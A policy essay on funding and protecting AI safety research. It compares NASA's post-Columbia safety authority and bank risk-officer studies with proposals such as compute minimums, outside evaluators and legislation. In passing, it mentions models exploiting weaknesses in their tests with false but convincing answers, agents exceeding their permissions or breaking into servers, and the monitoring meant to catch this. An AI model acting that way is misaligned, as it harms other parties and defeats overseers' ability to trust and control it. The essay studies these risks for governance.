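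Only this authority could grant waivers, which let a shuttle fly with a part that did not meet a requirement. NASA listed 4,222 shuttle components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Warwick reported that Stephen Turcotte, a Board member, said "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

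The Board also wanted NASA's headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct control of the shuttle's safety staff. Besides the power to stop a launch, the new authority would have had the money and people to find out whether a launch was dangerous. The 2025 agreements give OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee no such budget.

One model is the US Navy, whose submarine safety and nuclear propulsion programmes keep technical authority and its funding separate from the managers who run projects. The Navy has operated its reactors for more than 5,500 years in total without a reactor accident. Another model is the Aerospace Corporation, a government-funded research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force and is free of schedule and cost pressure. Of the launches it checked, 2.9 per cent failed, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. But the Air Force and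 commercial customers may have used different rockets, so the independent checks may not explain the whole gap.

NASA gave the new technical authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to senior engineers responsible for particular systems. It also set up an engineering and safety centre to run independent tests and analyses. Under Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, the agency soon revised the arrangement so that technical authority ran through the directors and engineers of its field centres. This brought the authority closer to the people doing the work, but may have made it less independent, because the centres rely on programmes for much of their work.

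### Chief risk officers and the people they report to

A chief risk officer is the executive responsible for identifying and limiting risk across a whole bank. This includes risks taken by traders and lenders, who often earn bonuses for this year's profits from investments that may cause large losses later.

It may matter whom a bank's risk officer reports to, because a chief executive who judges the officer's work is also responsible for the bank's growth and profits. An officer who reports to the board can take a dispute there without the chief executive's approval, although the directors may understand the bank's investments less well.

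Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared 372 American banks using 2006 data on their management. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officers reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than other banks in the sample. Banks whose risk officers reported to the chief executive did worse than the others. Both differences were statistically significant.

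Most of the other risk management features that Aebi and colleagues examined had no clear connection with performance. Banks with more independent boards did no better, and in some comparisons they did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that before the crisis, boards had pushed banks to take risks that shareholders welcomed. If so, reporting to the board would help only when directors wanted to hear about risk.

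Only 49 of the 372 banks had a risk officer on their executive board, so the comparison of reporting lines may depend on a fairly small number of banks. Cautious banks may also have been more likely to have their risk officers report directly to the board, and might have done better in the crisis whoever the officers reported to.

### Stronger risk management and smaller losses

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) followed 72 large American banking groups to study how much power their risk managers had. They used a statistical method to combine six facts about each group into one index. Four concerned the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: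 whether it included an independent director with financial experience, and whether it met more often than average.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's danger by its average share-price fall on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was 4.7 per cent across the sample. Between 1995 and 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical difference between banks) had a fall 5.4 per cent smaller the next year, which would reduce the average from 4.7 to about 4.4 per cent. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the fall was 13.2 per cent smaller, which would reduce the average to about 4.1 per cent.

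During the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, the same difference in banks' earlier scores was associated with 10.6 per cent lower share-price risk. Banks with higher scores also had a smaller share of bad loans and higher profits. The lower risk and fewer bad loans seemed to come mainly from better oversight by the board's risk committee, and the higher profits from a risk officer with more standing.

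A bank's attitude to risk could explain part of this, because a cautious bank may both take fewer risks and give its risk officer more power. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations by predicting each bank's score from changes at other banks of similar size after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The results were similar, but banks of similar size may also have had other things in common. Ellul and Yerramilli believe that both explanations matter and are very hard to tell apart.

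Banks with higher risk-management scores had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but not in other years. A chief executive who gave up profits for safety might therefore have seen little benefit in the share price until a crisis came. If investors in AI developers also don't reward safety in normal years, executives will have a similar problem defending money for safety research.

Bad experiences did not make banks much more careful either. The banks whose share prices fell most in 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the following decade. Banks of all kinds strengthened their risk management after 1999, but the hardest-hit banks did not improve more than the rest. This is a reason not to count on an accident, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to produce a lasting safety budget.

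Both studies mainly measure how banks and their shareholders fared, not the harm to taxpayers or to people who lost their jobs in the crisis.

### How a risk officer can make a bank take more risk

Appointing a risk officer may have encouraged banks to take risks. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) studied large American banks' use of new and complex derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's failure to repay. Many banks appointed chief risk officers after regulators introduced policies to control risk-taking, and their holdings of these derivatives then rose sharply.

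Pernell and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that risk officers saw their job as increasing the bank's return for the amount of risk it took, rather than reducing risk as far as possible. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that risk officers thought banks' safety margins did nothing for shareholders, so they cut those margins. Derivatives helped them bring risk close to the allowed limit.

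Suppose a bank's rules allow 100 units of risk. Managers who cannot measure risk well might stop at 70 in case they have made a mistake. A risk officer with better measurements might tell them they can safely go to 95. The bank still follows the rules and probably earns more, but its margin for error falls from 30 units to 5.

The risk officers also had their own careers to consider. An earlier version of the study, *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), describes how they tried to secure a role in managing the bank for its shareholders, which would have been difficult for an officer who always said no.

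The other explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Once a bank had a risk officer, other managers may have become less careful, even without the officer's encouragement, because they thought someone else was watching.

An AI developer could make the same mistakes. If its safety team develops better tests, executives might train or release a model they would otherwise have held back. That could be right if the tests are reliable, but the developer would have less room for error if they were not. Executives might also cite a large safety budget as a reason to take more risks elsewhere.

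Pernell's results do not directly contradict those of Ellul and Yerramilli. Pernell and her colleagues studied how appointing risk officers affected one kind of investment, while Ellul and Yerramilli studied how much power risk managers had and how far share prices fell. A risk officer with little power could reassure people without preventing any risk-taking. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with stronger risk management traded fewer derivatives in the crisis, but in the 2012 version they found no clear difference.

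### Making risk officers compulsory

After the crisis, Congress made some of these arrangements mandatory. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer. The committee needed an independent chair and had to meet at least quarterly.

*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks just above these thresholds with banks just below them. Banks of nearly the same size should otherwise be similar, so a difference in risk could be attributed to the requirement. The study found no effect from either the committee or the risk officer.

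They did find that risk fell after the law passed, but other parts of the law or the end of the crisis could explain this. The comparison also provides little evidence about the largest banks, which were far above the thresholds. All the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample already had a risk officer or someone in a similar post by 2008, so a law requiring one would have changed little for them.

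The studies of banks give more support to having a powerful risk officer than to requiring the job title. A developer could appoint a chief safety officer without giving that person any chips, any say over how others use theirs, or a way to reach the board.

### Independence and access

The case for separate funding is strongest for work that might delay a product, such as testing a model before release or monitoring AI agents. NASA's safety staff did similar work, and the programme that paid them was the one their findings could delay. A safety researcher at an AI developer will find it easier to report bad news if the manager whose model is late does not control the researcher's pay, promotion or access to chips.

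Moving the safety budget one level up may not be enough to protect it from schedule and revenue pressure. At NASA, the shuttle was one of several programmes under headquarters, which could fund safety engineering without running the shuttle's daily schedule. The chief executive of an AI developer could fund safety research outside the research division, but is also responsible for revenue and release dates. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's condition that the technical authority have no responsibility for schedule or cost would rule out chief executives such as Sam Altman, Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei from controlling the budget. Directors or trustees could meet the condition more easily, but they know less about the work.

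Besides money and chips, safety researchers also need the newest models before release, records of how those models were trained, and conversations with the people who trained them. A separately funded team with thousands of chips but only last year's model can do useful work, but only on that model. If the team that builds the models can withhold them, it can still decide what the safety team studies.

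Some of NASA's safety staff had too little contact with the engineers whose work they checked, while others had too little independence. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that engineers who studied the safety of the whole system worked apart from the mainstream engineers and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. At the Kennedy Space Center, quality inspectors worked inside the division that prepared shuttles for launch, and the Board worried that they would become too familiar with the work they checked.

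Banks have a similar difficulty. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* describes risk departments that must make sure the bank follows the rules, while guidelines also encourage them to act as partners to the business. Risk staff who act as partners hear about a deal early enough to change it, but if they helped design it, they may be reluctant to say later that it is too dangerous.

The organisations the Board admired combined independence with close knowledge of the work. The Aerospace Corporation had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratory, and followed each launch from the first design requirements until after the flight. The Navy's nuclear programme regularly moved senior headquarters staff into field posts. It also made safety the job of the engineers who owned the technical requirements, not of a separate group of inspectors.

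An AI developer could place safety researchers in the teams that build its models while someone outside those teams controls the researchers' pay and chips. The researchers would see problems early and could suggest changes before training finished. But more people would have access to the company's most valuable secrets, and engineers might speak less freely to a colleague who could report them to the board. The researchers might also come to share their team's enthusiasm for the model, even if another department paid them.

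Separate funding may help long-term research less than it helps safety checks. It would stop a research head from taking an unfashionable project's chips, a protection that OpenAI's Superalignment team needed. But the people who build models would still have to adopt the project's findings, and they may be less interested in a method they did not help develop.

### Judging risks that are hard to measure

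NASA and the banks could measure many of their risks better than AI developers can. NASA engineers can fire foam at a wing panel and see whether it breaks. Bank shares trade about 250 days a year, so each year Ellul and Yerramilli had 12 or 13 days in the worst 5 per cent to study for each bank. AI developers can count smaller failures, such as agents that exceed their permissions, but nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by AI systems more capable than people.

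A NASA engineer can refuse a waiver by pointing to a requirement that a part does not meet. AI developers have no comparably precise test for whether a model would deceive its users in a situation nobody has tried, which makes NASA's technical authority harder to copy. Safety researchers would often have to ask for chips or a delay based on their judgment, and executives could reasonably disagree.

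NASA and the banks understood their risks less well than they believed. Shuttle managers drew the wrong conclusion from 22 years of experience with foam. Some banks did not realise how much they had staked on American mortgages, because they held part of the risk through other companies and complex securities. Independent staff with the means to test such beliefs might have found the errors sooner.

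The Board's rule that managers must prove an operation safe would be hard to apply to AI. If a safety authority demanded that level of proof for a very capable model, it might never approve one. If it accepted less, it would have to decide how much evidence was enough, and it would need its own tests to avoid relying on the people who wanted to release the model.

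## Proposals for a fixed safety share and for outside checks

The investigators of the Columbia accident wanted NASA's safety engineers to be funded by someone other than the programme they checked. Other proposals set a minimum for safety research, or let people outside a company's management check how much funding it gets. The best-known minimum comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early research behind today's AI models. *Science* published the 25-author paper in May 2024.

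### The call for one third

Bengio and colleagues argued that developers could not solve the main safety problems just by training larger models. A more capable model can exploit more weaknesses in its tests, for example by giving false but convincing answers. These problems need separate research, yet by one estimate only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications dealt with safety. Because few people had worked on many of the problems, more money might well produce progress. Without that progress, a developer would have to either risk creating unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take that risk.

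The one-third figure is a judgment, and the paper contains no calculation to support it. Bengio and colleagues call it comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but if the rest of the budget all goes to capability research, safety gets only half as much as capabilities. They also define safety work broadly, including overseeing very capable systems, studying what happens inside a model, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and helping society defend itself against attacks that use AI.

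Developers have given lower figures. Anthropic's estimate of 6 per cent for one week in July 2026 is less than a fifth of what Bengio and colleagues asked for, though it covers only compute and may include a narrower range of work. OpenAI promised its 20 per cent three months before the paper first appeared.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, suggested that the US government require developers to give at least 5 per cent of their compute to safety research, rising later to perhaps 25 per cent. Its *How to pace the US frontier* combines the higher figure with a rule that 70 per cent of compute must serve outside customers. That would leave 5 per cent for capability research, because the plan is meant to slow AI development as well as support safety research.

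These percentages are shares of all compute, so they are hard to compare with one third of a research budget. Under the stricter version, safety would get 25 of the 30 units left for research, or 83 per cent. The starting minimum of 5 per cent is much lower. Anthropic may already be close to it, since the 6 per cent of research compute it used for safety was roughly 4 per cent of its total compute.

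### One company with three safety shares

Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for research and development and divides them like this:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Research that serves only safety | 6 |
| Monitoring the company's own AI agents | 9 |
| Training models to follow instructions | 20 |
| Capability research | 65 |

If the company counts only the first line, its safety share is 6 per cent. Adding monitoring raises the share to 15 per cent, and adding instruction training as well raises it to 35 per cent, which meets the one-third target without any change in how the company allocates its resources. On the strictest count, the company would have to move more than 27 units, about two-fifths of its capability research, to meet the target.

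Under the strictest count, however, the company could raise its reported share from 6 to 15 per cent by switching off its monitors and giving their 9 units to safety research. It would then no longer notice an agent breaking into another company's servers. The broadest count is worse, because it lets a company claim credit for training it would do anyway to please customers. A company could avoid both problems by reporting each line separately, and a regulator could set one minimum for monitoring and another for research that serves only safety.

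The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could draw these lines, since the company knows far more about its research and much of that research serves both safety and capabilities. It proposes instead that developers publish the results of everything they run on their safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code, and that auditors check that they do. A developer that used those chips for capability research would then pay the full cost of work its competitors could use for free.

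Publication could make the research less useful. A team might avoid experimenting on the company's newest model because the published code would reveal how the model works. The AI Futures Project would therefore exempt code that gives away a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. It would also start the required share at 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capability research. Requiring publication seems a better way to deal with capability research relabelled as safety than writing a longer definition of safety, though some safety research, such as testing whether a model can help make a weapon, is dangerous to publish in full.

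### A share, an amount, a headcount or a result

A percentage gives safety research more compute as the company grows. If the company in the example doubles its compute to 200 units, 6 per cent becomes 12 units, whereas a fixed amount of 6 units falls to 3 per cent. But a fixed amount protects safety research when compute is short. If the company cuts its research compute to 50 units to serve more customers, 6 per cent is 3 units. A fixed amount also makes long experiments easier to plan, because safety researchers know how many chips they will have. A rule could require 6 units or 6 per cent, whichever is larger.

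Gan tests constant safety shares in a model that covers the period in which AI progress is fastest and most dangerous. Committing to a share before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless safety work also speeds up capability research. But the timing of safety work matters, because knowledge gained early reduces all the later risk. In one scenario, a developer running at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Extra safety compute, most of it early, lowers this to 51 per cent, but customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the result illustrates the value of acting early and is not a forecast.

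A minimum share for safety also doesn't settle whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research. Gan finds that taking them from customers is cheaper if customers could use all the compute freed when capability research ends, unless research takes more than about 64 per cent of a developer's compute. According to its 2026 accounts, one leading developer put at least 73 per cent of its compute spending towards something other than paying customers, so capability research would be the cheaper source there.

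A staff count is the easiest figure for outsiders to estimate, but a company can raise it by changing job titles or by hiring people without adding resources for them to work with. If 60 safety researchers share 6 units of compute, each has a tenth of a unit. Doubling the staff without adding compute reduces that to a twentieth.

A regulator could instead require a result and let the company decide how much compute to use. For example, an independent tester might hide 100 simulated break-ins among the tasks of a company's agents and require its monitors to catch 95. The company would then have to use only as much compute as it needed to pass, which might be 4 units or 14, rather than a fixed 9.

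The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule would limit risk itself, with several outside assessors estimating each company's risk. Its example limit is a 1 per cent chance per month of a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. If three companies each ran that risk independently for 18 months, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be about 42 per cent. The group calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with the American aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It proposes the figure because it thinks companies would run a much greater risk at full speed.

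The assessors would have no record of past catastrophes to work from, and companies would press them for low estimates. A government could also use such a subjective test to punish a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a percentage that applies to everyone. The AI Futures Project also admits that a limit on near-term risk may do little for long-term research. A required result therefore suits monitoring and testing, where someone can check whether the work succeeded. A reserved amount or share better protects research that may take years to show results.

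### Who must oversee the resources

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety and security chapter, they promise to define who is responsible for managing the most serious risks from their models. Their management bodies must also oversee whether those people get suitable resources, including staff, money, information and compute, but the code does not set an amount for the safety budget.

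This would have helped the Superalignment team in one respect, because the team had no regular way to tell OpenAI's directors about a refused request. Under the code, the company's leaders should at least ask whether the responsible staff have enough compute. But the company decides what is suitable, and it can treat its executives as the relevant management for much of this work. The code covers resources for managing the risks of the company's own models, and that may not include research into systems it has yet to build.

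American state laws focus on disclosure. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, California and New York both require developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they evaluate catastrophic risks, and system cards assessing the abilities and risks of particular models. Other duties include reporting incidents and obtaining independent evaluations. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, has criticised a draft federal bill that would bar states from imposing any of these duties and override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York.

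None of these duties sets an amount of money or compute. They may still affect the budget, because a developer that publicly promises to run certain tests has to pay for them. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can keep that cost down by promising less. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* calls California's law "relatively light touch" and notes that it passed almost three years after ChatGPT appeared.

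Congress has been considering similar duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to describe how they review risk assessments before using a model internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend laws of this kind, along with public disclosure of how companies manage the risks of automated AI research. A regulator with that information would know more about a safety team's purpose, but not necessarily how many chips the team had.

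In September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, so the committee's power depends on each company. Dario Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company backed out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

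In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI start-up to have a board committee on safety. The committee would have three members, all independent directors and experts in AI safety. It would recommend risk-management rules to the full board and require regular audits.

Fan and Nguyen model their committee on the audit committees of listed American companies, which must approve the financial auditors' work in advance. With the same power, a safety committee could choose its own auditors and insist that the company pay them. But Fan and Nguyen do not propose giving it control of the safety research budget, so executives could accept every audit and still refuse a research team's request for chips. The study of compulsory risk committees at banks is also discouraging, since it found no effect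 on risk. Requiring members to be experts would help with one weakness of existing boards, though many of the best-qualified people have worked for the developers they would oversee.

### Evaluators inside the company

People outside a company's management may be able to see its safety spending, advise on it, block other work until it is adequate, or redirect resources themselves. Embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, mainly have the first two powers. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to require something similar, with auditors on site from the start of a model's development.

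METR's 2026 review of Anthropic gives some idea of what outside evaluators could see. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. This access allowed METR to say confidently that faster growth in compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving faster. An evaluator with the same access could probably work out how much compute the safety teams received.

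Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, said the review was separate from the embedded evaluation that the company promised in September and began well before that promise. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the missing details were commercially sensitive. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods but a weak one for withholding a safety team's share of the chips, from which a competitor would learn almost nothing about how to train a better model.

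Evaluators can also catch a company's mistakes. In a review of an Anthropic risk report in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company had treated one missing answer as negative when it summarised a staff survey. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options. An evaluator could likewise check a reported safety share by asking which jobs the company had counted.

Anthropic did not have to follow that advice. After the autumn review, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She could say so publicly, but neither she nor METR could make the company spend more on safety. The legislation Anthropic proposed in June would require developers to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator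 would publish a review, but would presumably depend on the developer for its next contract unless someone else paid.

### A staff representative

Employees already know much of what an evaluator would have to find out. Brookings' *Researchers United*, written by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that employees press their companies to let them elect a director or form a council that advises executives. Its argument is that very few researchers can improve the most advanced models, so a developer has much more to lose than most companies if they leave. OpenAI's staff used this leverage in 2023 to force the board to take Altman back.

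An advisory council could tell executives that a safety team was short of chips, but the Brookings essay concedes that company leaders control the budgets. An elected director could report the shortage to the whole board and vote on the matter. That would give OpenAI's safety researchers the link to the board that they lack, although the director would need other directors' support to block or redirect spending.

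Employees might not choose a director who favoured safety research. Many work on capability research and own company shares, and OpenAI's staff used their power to support the chief executive against the directors. However, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to help develop the tools to pace AI development. A separate vote for safety staff would produce a stronger advocate for safety research, though deciding who counts as safety staff would again be a problem.

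A representative would also need protection from dismissal. Wiblin describes how OpenAI fired three safety researchers in simultaneous meetings and, by their account, gave each a different reason. The company later cited a more serious breach of trust but did not explain it, and the Wall Street Journal linked the dismissals to an investigation into leaks. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, a researcher who sees colleagues dismissed this way may hesitate to complain to a director about compute.

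### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Amodei wants the government to have a power that evaluators and staff lack. He had already called for the state to be able to block dangerous models in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his essay of 30 November, he set out five principles for a law:

- Developers would assess the risks of a new model before training it or using it internally.
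- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the most advanced models and could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each developer.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The government could stop the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him.

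None of these principles sets a safety research budget, but the last could greatly affect one. If a developer cannot train its next model until its safeguards improve, its executives have a commercial reason to pay for the research early. Anthropic's old promise to pause worked similarly, but it bound only Anthropic. A law that bound every American developer would make it harder for a careless competitor to go ahead.

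The waiting period would also change how developers use their best models. If a developer finished a major model every six months, a 90-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for about half its time as the newest model. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would do so for about 8 per cent of that time. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months, which in this example would keep capability researchers from ever using the newest model. Amodei's proposal does not require a developer to give safety researchers more chips during the wait, so the developer could use its chips to serve customers.

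Fist and Khan come closer to redirecting resources, although they are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They would first define which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a developer crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to safer work. The Institute for Progress, where they work, counts serving customers and developing new applications as safer work, along with safety research and efforts to make society more resilient. A developer might therefore move all of that compute and staff to serving customers, which earns money, unless the incentive for safety research were larger. Only the AI Futures Project's proposal would directly guarantee safety research a share.

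Some politicians think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a law to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and Casar called for such a ban again the same evening, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

A ban would end the argument over how much compute such systems get, but developers would still need safety research on the models that remained legal.

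### Waste and faster rivals

A large minimum could waste compute. Suppose the company in the example has 30 safety researchers who use 6 units of compute, and it must suddenly give them 33 units. Unless they have experiments ready that need more than five times as much compute, some of it will go to hurried work or sit idle. Talented researchers are also scarce, and a rush to hire them could draw them away from universities and non-profits.

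A gradual increase would help, and so would letting a team save unused compute for later. The AI Futures Project would also let developers donate compute to outside safety non-profits, which may have good ideas and too few chips. AI agents may also reduce the problem, because they can run experiments that once needed more people. Gan's finding that early safety research is worth the most is a reason to phase in the increase fairly quickly.

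A developer that sets aside a third on its own could also lose ground to competitors. In one version of Gan's model, the pace of capability research varies with the square root of the compute it uses. If the company in the example moves 27.3 units out of capability research, that research falls from 65 units to 37.7 and slows by about 24 per cent. Progress that used to take 12 months would take almost 16, and a leading developer could lose its position in that time.

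A law that applied the same minimum to every American developer would remove most of this disadvantage at home. It would not bind Chinese developers, which Amodei estimates are no more than 6 to 12 months behind in most cases. Trump has argued for lighter rules by citing the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom. Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies have time to be careful. The AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would slow China too, because the models Chinese companies could copy or steal would be less advanced. That effect is uncertain, and it would shrink as Chinese developers relied more on their own research.

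### Companies that write their own rules

Developers have proposed many of these rules themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law in June 2026, the same week Altman met congressional leaders. Critics of Amodei's plans worry that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over industry standards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. A company with billions of dollars can pay for audits that a small competitor cannot afford.

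The strength of an outside check can depend on its details, as shown by a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately and that later leaked. Wiblin says that only the Commerce Secretary could seek an order to halt training, and only from one federal court in Washington. The government would have to prove that the danger was imminent and that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days. The draft also seemed intended to stop states from halting a model themselves, but a drafting error made that part ineffective.

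A power this hard to use would give executives little reason to spend on safety in advance. They could expect training to continue unless the government proved that a catastrophe was close, and by then it would be too late to start research that takes several years.

Anthropic had some reason to want limits, because officials in the Trump administration have been hostile to the company, and Wiblin accepts that they might use a broad power to extract political concessions. He would rather leave the power to halt a model with states such as California for now. If federal law must override state law, he would let state attorneys general apply to the court as well, so that a halt did not depend on one official. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and the company said it would rewrite the part of the bill that overrides state laws. In his November outline, federal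 law would set a minimum and states could go further.
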